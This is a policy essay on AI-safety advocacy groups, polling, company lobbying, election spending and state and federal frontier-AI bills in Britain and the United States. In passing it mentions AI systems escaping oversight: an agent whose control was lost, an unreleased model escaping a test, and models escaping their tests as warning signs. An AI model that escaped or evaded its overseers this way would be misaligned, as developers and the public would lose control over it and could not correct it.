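| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | A treaty led by the United States and China | Persuading people close to President Trump | $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |

Several of these groups depend on the same few people. Tallinn co-founded FLI and provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also supported MIRI. The Guardian's *Scores of UK Parliamentarians Join Call to Regulate Most Powerful AI Systems* (2025) names him as a supporter of ControlAI's campaign. Opponents can use this to portray the movement as the project of a few rich technologists, and several groups could lose money if one donor changed his mind.

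The Baruch coalition, the smallest group, has perhaps the most ambitious plan. It is named after a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. Its president, Guerreschi, thinks about a dozen people could persuade Trump to take the lead on a treaty with Xi Jinping. The coalition has written profiles of possible allies, such as Vice President JD Vance and Steve Bannon, and toured the United States in October 2025 to seek introductions. There is no sign yet that this has worked. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Still, the coalition was spending only $7,500 a month, so its failure so far is weak evidence about whether a better-funded attempt could succeed.

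### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no connections in Parliament. Its staff briefed those who agreed to meet and asked them to sign a statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three employees did most of this work, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Nearly half of the politicians they met who didn't already support the campaign went on to sign. Emails from the public were much less effective. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which won over perhaps five to ten signatories.

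lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. The essay's two writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. The ranking also depends on whom one counts. ControlAI signed up about 94 politicians a year, but only about 46 of its 125 signatories were members of the House of Commons, or 35 a year. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. It had a famous issue and a sympathetic press, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for an unfamiliar subject.

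But 46 MPs are only 7% of the Commons. Friends of the Earth got 64% of MPs to sign a motion calling for a climate law, and Parliament passed the law in 2008. ControlAI also mostly reaches politicians outside the government, while AI companies talk to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, but only about one with ControlAI.

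Some experimental evidence also suggests that lobbying often achieves little. In four experiments in two American state legislatures, the political scientist Adam Zelizer and colleagues randomly chose which legislators an interest group would lobby, and found no clear effect on their support for its bills. Briefings may have a larger effect on legislators who have never heard of the subject, but nobody has tested ControlAI's briefings with a randomized experiment.

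ControlAI has expanded abroad, and by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). One employee met about 100 Canadian legislators in nine months, and people from ControlAI, MIRI and FLI testified at hearings in the Canadian Parliament. In the United States, ControlAI gave congressional offices of both parties a draft bill to prohibit superintelligence. None of this has yet changed the law in either country.

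### What followed in British law

The British campaign has got further, though the government has rejected its main request. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. The government later rejected a similar amendment in the House of Lords. It argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking a model at home would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

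In October, the government proposed its own clause for the same bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies worldwide and test their systems. *Cyber security* (Miller) describes a more modest power to gather information after an incident in which someone lost oversight or control of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what this would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

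ControlAI may deserve some credit for getting MPs to discuss the issue early. But Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, writes that many people think the Lords added AI agents to the bill because of the attack on Hugging Face.

ControlAI also wrote a bill to ban superintelligence, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as its *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. Sobel introduced it on 8 September as a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law without government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to back the bill but said it was exploring narrower measures. More than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham three days later, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, Stan reports. More Westminster politicians, 93 in all, had signed ControlAI's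 earlier statement, which asked only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Some people who want such regulation evidently don't want a ban, or didn't want to sign for one.

Burnham has since accepted part of what the letter's signatories asked for. They wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. On 30 November he promised to make AI the main subject of that presidency and to seek a "Manchester Compact" at the November 2027 summit, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the guardrails he wants, including human control, incident reports and independent checks, but does not mention a ban on superintelligence. Burnham attributed his concern to warnings from the AI Security Institute and conversations with AI company leaders,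 so it is hard to say how much the campaign contributed.

### Open letters

Open letters are easy to organise and good at attracting attention, but signing one commits the signatory to little. In March 2023 FLI published a letter asking all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer paused. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement didn't ask for any particular law, but campaigners can still use it to cite the companies' own leaders, as ControlAI does in the first line of its British statement.

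In October 2025, FLI went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). People with opposing politics signed it, from Bannon to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. *Cheat Sheet*, a guide for volunteer lobbyists, puts the total at more than 136,000 signatories. No country has enacted such a ban.

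Famous supporters don't always want the same thing. In July, Fortune (2026) described Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, as leading ControlAI's effort in Britain, with the personal endorsement of the historian Yuval Noah Harari. But she told the magazine that Britain was falling behind in AI and needed to keep a stake in developing it. Her view is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but a campaign whose supporters have different aims may struggle to keep them together when it has to settle the details of a law.

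### Resignations, endorsements and protest

Jacob Coxon's resignation post probably reached more people than any of these letters. When he left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 153 million views within 36 hours, according to Common Dreams. Two safety researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then said publicly that AI developers do believe their technology could cause human extinction. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development.

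Wiblin thinks Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. More than 100 House Democrats asked the Republican speaker to cancel the pre-election recess so that they could write AI safeguards, but he sent members home.

Current employees have also supported specific bills. The Los Angeles Times reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders-Casar ban in a personal capacity and said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Insiders like Scholz are persuasive because they know the work and risk their careers by speaking out. But the few who do may be more worried than their colleagues, and their jobs don't give them a reliable way to measure the chance of extinction.

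Protest has attracted far fewer people. In June 2025 PauseAI brought about 60 protesters to Google DeepMind's London office to complain that Google had released a model without promptly publishing its safety tests. Two months later, about 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. That September, a few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but neither company stopped developing frontier models.

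Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported in 2020 that people identified less with protesters who blocked traffic or damaged property, and so supported their cause less. PauseAI's lawful demonstrations are probably less likely than blockades to reduce support for its cause.

### What the public wants

Most Americans say in polls that they want AI rules, but pollsters ask about different things. The following four polls come from Gallup, the Pew Research Center, FLI and YouGov.

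| Poll of US adults | Sponsor and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Special Competitive Studies Project; about 3,100 | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Pew, August 2024 | Pew; about 5,400 | Whether they worry more that government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
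| FLI, autumn 2025 | FLI; 2,000 | When anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% only once proven safe, or never |
| YouGov, April 2023 | YouGov; about 20,000 | Whether to have a six-month pause, after mention of the technology leaders who wanted one | About 60% in favour |

Campaigners often claim more than these poll answers support. Wiblin cites a finding like Gallup's, that four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. But people can want rules without wanting a ban or an approval regime, and Gallup's question didn't mention China. FLI's 64% includes both people who would allow superhuman AI once it is proven safe and people who would never allow it. The most popular figure in *Cheat Sheet* is that 97% of Americans think AI needs rules, a view so general that almost any bill would satisfy it.

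Wording can also change the result. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked about 2,400 Americans a different version of the pause question in April 2023 and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Support was nine points lower, which could decide a close vote, but the samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Readers can't judge the wording behind some widely quoted numbers. Guerreschi, for example, writes that 77% of American voters support a strong international AI treaty but names neither the pollster nor the question.

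Polls also don't show whether people will vote on the issue. Wiblin estimates that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against Republicans in the 2026 midterms. But much of the local anger was about data centres. Voters considered about 45 ballot measures on them and passed about 33 that restricted them, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by making electricity cheaper, without passing a law on frontier models.

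### Whether to ask for a ban

The groups disagree most about how much to ask for. ControlAI and MIRI want a halt because they think weaker rules would leave the main danger in place. Encode has worked for laws that legislators were more likely to pass, and it co-sponsored California's disclosure law, S.B. 53. The modest approach has the advantage of having produced a law, while no legislature has passed a ban. But S.B. 53 doesn't give anyone the power to stop a model, so its passage doesn't show that modest laws lead to stronger ones.

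The coalition letter of September 2026 took a position between these. ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Encode, FLI and Consumer Reports, asked the Senate for three things:

- The government, not the companies, should set mandatory safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should examine models before internal as well as external deployment.
- Federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed.

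ControlAI and PauseAI did not sign the letter, and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, signed only as an individual. A group can support both the letter and a ban, as FLI does. In November a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act proposed letting states go beyond its rules, as the coalition had asked, though many state officials wanted the same thing. Congress had enacted none of the three requests by early December.

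Some campaigners hope that calls for a ban will make modest rules look more reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested a similar idea in 2022, in experiments about the animal rights and climate movements with 2,772 people. A radical group made people more favourable to a moderate group in the same movement, but because of its tactics, such as damaging property, and not its more extreme demands. This suggests that asking for a ban might help modest bills less than these campaigners hope, although AI could be different.

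Wiblin expects "ban superintelligence" to become the public slogan after the next shock because it is easy to explain. Supporters of narrower laws might then find the slogan useful too.

### Whether to work with the companies

OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026 and urged Congress to "act now", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. That support could help campaigners, since industry opposition helped defeat California's tougher bill in 2024. Companies also have technical knowledge that legislators lack.

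The danger is that companies will support only rules they can easily meet. In the coalition letter, ARI and its allies wrote that AI developers "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Relations have sometimes been openly hostile. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for information about its funding and its work on S.B. 53. Encode said that Musk did not fund it and called the subpoena intimidation.

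A campaign group can accept a company's support for a binding law without accepting the company's draft. That becomes harder if the company will withdraw its support over the most important clauses, such as the one on who decides when to stop a model. Campaigners who depend on company leaders' warnings also take a risk, because legislators may stop worrying if those leaders later announce that their models are safe.

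### Extinction or present harms

ControlAI talks about extinction directly. The coalition letter also mentioned existential risk, but it added whistleblower protections and child safety, which helps explain why Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed it.

In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People in every group were still more concerned about the immediate harms. The experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. They measured opinions soon after people read a short text, so they can't show which message would win votes months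 later.

The more practical risk for campaigners is getting a law that addresses a different problem. Concern about chatbots and children, for example, could produce a good law on chatbots that does nothing about an unreleased model escaping from a test. Campaigners who want limits on frontier models therefore have to ask for them specifically, even when their coalition partners have other priorities.

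### Polarisation, early alarms and bad law

A campaign can lose supporters if its cause becomes identified with one party, and the superintelligence ban has moved in that direction in the United States. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) presents it as a cause of the Democratic left, and Casar wants it to be a top priority for Democrats. That may help the bill within the party, but 56 Democratic senators can't overcome a filibuster, much less a veto.

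Party differences among voters still appear small. In Gallup's poll, 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted to keep safety rules. Republican senators such as Josh Hawley have also led efforts to regulate AI. But voters often take cues from party leaders, so a long fight between Trump and Sanders could widen the gap. A campaign that relies on one party can also lose much of its support when that party loses an election. In Britain, the Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak but only 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election, according to lgonza.

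Campaigners can also lose credibility if their warnings don't come true. FLI's 2023 letter didn't predict a catastrophe by a particular date, but sceptics can still point out that developers have released many models far more capable than GPT-4 in the three years since, and none has caused one. Coxon gave a clearer deadline when he told Fox News that some people in the field expect AI to begin building its own successors within six months. If that doesn't happen, opponents will quote it against campaigners. Sanders says he would rather be called an alarmist than be asleep at the wheel. Campaigners could avoid some of the damage by describing warning signs, such as models escaping their tests, without giving dates.

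The opposite danger is that a warning comes true and legislators act too quickly. Wiblin expects that after a severe incident many legislators who know little about AI will join the debate, and that the public may want to punish companies whether or not that improves safety. He wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think. He suggests that in the meantime Congress could hold hearings to make companies say under oath which models they are training and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety tests.

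Having a draft ready also has risks. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and officials used the occasion to obtain surveillance powers they had wanted for years. Similar haste might help AI campaigners get a better law, but it might also help a company that wants weak federal rules to replace strong state ones. Campaigners could limit the damage by publishing their drafts early so that critics can find the faults, and by including an expiry date that forces Congress to reconsider the law.

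## What company lobbying, money and elections have done to the law

AI companies, their investors and their trade groups lobby on the same bills as the campaigners, and some also pay for election advertising. Comparing successive versions of a bill shows what its opponents gained, but not why legislators agreed to the changes.

### How California's bill became milder

S.B. 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was much stricter than California's current law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarises what the bill would have required. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model and keep the ability to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess its risks and add reasonable safeguards, with outside auditors checking their work. The bill would also have banned releasing or using any model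 that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that safety rules should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Eight of the state's Democrats in Congress also asked Newsom for a veto. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, dropped a proposed enforcement division and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain.

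In his veto message Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted rules based on more evidence about where AI was heading. He appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Wiener based S.B. 53 on their recommendations.

| | S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024 | S.B. 53 with the committee's amendments, July 2025 | S.B. 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
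| Ban on unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developers disclose whether they have it | No duty |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Yearly, from 2030 | None |
| When developers must report a loss of control | If it raises the risk of a catastrophe | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | If it causes death or injury |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue above $100 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
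| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

S.B. 53 also kept written safety plans, incident reports and a proposal for a public computing cluster. Wiener had made the largest cut before the bill reached the committee, when he dropped the ban on dangerous releases. The bill that lobbyists then worked on already let developers decide whether to make such releases.

One of the smaller cuts might have mattered in 2026. If Hugging Face lost money because of the July 2026 attack, the committee's version would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack as a loss of control, but the signed law does not. Another change made the law stricter. The July 2025 text defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered the threshold to 50, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation.

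S.B. 53 also had opponents, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let developers satisfy the law by following federal or European rules, and the final text partly allows this for incident reports. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few weeks before Newsom signed it.

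### How New York followed California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In October, MultiState predicted that Newsom's signature on S.B. 53 would give Governor Kathy Hochul political cover to sign the act, and noted that New York governors can ask for amendments before signing. In December, Hochul asked for amendments and signed the act.

The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The original version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, while the final version's main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million.

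Hochul presented the result as a common standard with California. Eight days before her announcement, President Trump had ordered his new task force to challenge state AI laws, so she also had a reason to avoid adding to the "patchwork" that he and the companies complained about. In both states, legislators voted for the stricter text and the governor stopped it.

### The fight over state laws

In Washington, much of the industry has asked for one national rule that overrides state laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed to a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, but withdrew from the deal. The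 margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was certain to fail.

The administration then pressured individual states. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier-AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then won a primary against a sitting Republican state senator with 69.5% of the vote, Broadband Breakfast reports. The White House's opposition to his bill did not stop him from winning, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

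Colorado also weakened its AI law under legal pressure. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the 2024 law, and the governor signed the replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that month even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, had asked for a veto.

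The FRONTIER Act changed in the opposite direction. Its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published that draft in June. The same week, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Twelve days after the draft's release, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose overriding state laws.

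The July bill overrode state duties in only three areas, and in November Trahan proposed letting states keep stronger laws in those areas too. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that she wants audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to these changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, which could make it harder to win Republican votes in the Senate.

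### Why Congress passed nothing before the midterms

Congress had little time to consider the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which both date from 23 July, before members left to campaign. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce their own bill as early as the following week. They were still arguing over its contents when Congress left.

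A lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Obernolte's bill to protect AI whistleblowers went to a House committee in May 2025, and by late November 2026 the committee had not taken it up for amendment and a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast. A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents can stop it at any of these stages. After the election, the spokesman for Leading the Future, a political group that wants light regulation, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

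### What the companies asked for in private

OpenAI has consistently preferred federal rules to state ones, but it has changed its position on whether they should be compulsory. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for licences in 2023. That June, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had earlier urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" in the AI Act. OpenAI said that officials had asked for its views. It later opposed S.B. 1047, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. In September 2026 it asked for mandatory national rules.

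Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". In October, its representatives were privately showing members of Congress a draft bill that would override some state laws, including California's, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The two positions are compatible if the draft counts as a strong federal law. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft followed a policy framework the company had already published. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

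Meta called S.B. 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. A few weeks earlier, it had announced a political committee to support California candidates who favoured light AI regulation, and it soon added another for other states. Meta said it supported balanced regulation and wanted to avoid conflicting state laws. It may have created the committees more to prevent similar laws than to repeal S.B. 53.

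Trade groups can make demands that their members might not want to defend in public. One such group, CCIA, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions.

Official lobbying reports show little about these positions. For 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. The reports cover every subject a company lobbied on, from taxes to privacy, and they list bills but not whether the company supported them.

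### What the election money bought

Much of the election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The table compares the two largest AI networks, using figures mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
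|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

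Leading the Future's main committee reported raising $50.3 million in 2025, including $25 million from the Brockmans and $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that can run issue ads without naming its donors. Brad Carson is president of ARI and co-founded Public First, so the campaign to keep state laws has close ties to a network that an AI company helped to fund.

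Leading the Future's win rate of 85% is weak evidence of its influence. A committee could get the same record by backing 41 certain winners and losing every close race. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, used the strategy of backing likely winners. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

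The Bores race is a better test. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan, and Leading the Future made him its main target. He lost the June primary even though Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him, so money alone can't explain his defeat. The attack may also have hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million.

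After that the networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal filings that HR NEWS summarises, found that the two largest spent $50.7 million in primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the biggest exception, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

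Even winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules. Public First may have chosen better by backing Celeste Maloy, one of the three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act outline, and helping to elect Scott Wiener, who will bring his experience with both California bills to the House.

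### What voters said about AI

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats on 3 November. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Two-thirds told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good.

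The 56% figure can't show how many people voted on AI safety, because the question asked about AI and data centres together and voters could name several major factors. CBS News (2026) concluded from its own exit poll that the election was mainly a referendum on Trump and that economic frustration hurt his party. Democrats would probably have gained many seats even if nobody had mentioned AI.

The two-thirds figure is clearer evidence of what people think of AI, but it doesn't show which law they want. Politicians may still act on the results. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money.

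### Who will write the next bill

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and Democrats haven't settled which committee should lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against such a panel to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not said what he prefers. The choice matters because the lead committee's chair decides which bill its members work from.

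Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the House science committee, names AI, quantum technology and fusion as three priorities. She told FedScoop, in *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, that party politics could make AI laws harder to pass than laws on the other two. In 2024 she was among the California Democrats who asked Newsom to veto S.B. 1047, so a Democratic chair will not necessarily favour the strictest bill.

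Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states go further. He also wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends.

Other members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members by the end of November. Its co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. They plan to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions. A caucus can't subpoena a company or send a bill to the House floor, so its influence will depend on the committees.

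Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Many of the plans collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) concern Nvidia's chip sales and government surveillance. Democrats have also signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. That inquiry would probably help more with a frontier-AI law, because legislators could obtain records that developers can now keep private.

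More than 50 groups, led by ARI, Encode and two others, have asked Schumer and Jeffries to keep the industry's allies from chairing the relevant committees. One of their conditions, listed in Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, is refusing money from industry-backed political committees such as Leading the Future. Applied strictly, this would also exclude people who accepted help from Public First, because Anthropic gave it money.

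Whoever writes the bill, overriding a veto by Trump would take 31 House Republicans as well as the 11 in the Senate.

### What caused the changes

Company consent is the explanation that best fits the state laws. California's first bill failed when most leading developers fought it, and a later version that Anthropic endorsed, S.B. 53, became law. But consent can't be essential, because S.B. 53 and Connecticut's law both passed despite opposition from trade groups. Governors Newsom and Hochul may also have preferred milder rules for their own reasons, such as keeping technology jobs in their states.

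Individual politicians made a visible difference. Wiener tried again after the veto, and Blackburn's withdrawal doomed the moratorium. Trahan reversed her position on state laws, although pressure on her had been building since June, through advertisements, state legislators' objections and then an election. Her November proposal came 16 days after the vote.

Incidents were not necessary for the milder laws to pass. California and New York acted, and the Senate rejected the moratorium, before any developer had disclosed an attack like the one on Hugging Face. That attack clearly prompted Lieu's bill, but it can't have been the origin of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a draft published in June.

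The effect of public opinion is harder to assess. Most Americans already favoured AI rules when Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, so public support alone was not enough to make the bill law. It may matter more now that politicians think voters care about the issue.

The effect of money may be mostly invisible. Election results don't show how many legislators decided not to write a bill after seeing what happened to Bores, or how many decided to write one after Graham lost.

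Researchers can't separate the causes with so few cases. The cases also aren't independent, because New York copied California and the federal drafts borrowed from both. A better test would compare many similar bills, some that the companies fought and some that they ignored. MultiState tracked 1,102 AI bills in the states in 2025, but only about a dozen concerned AI safety, and Congress has not passed a frontier-AI law that researchers could compare with the bills that failed there.
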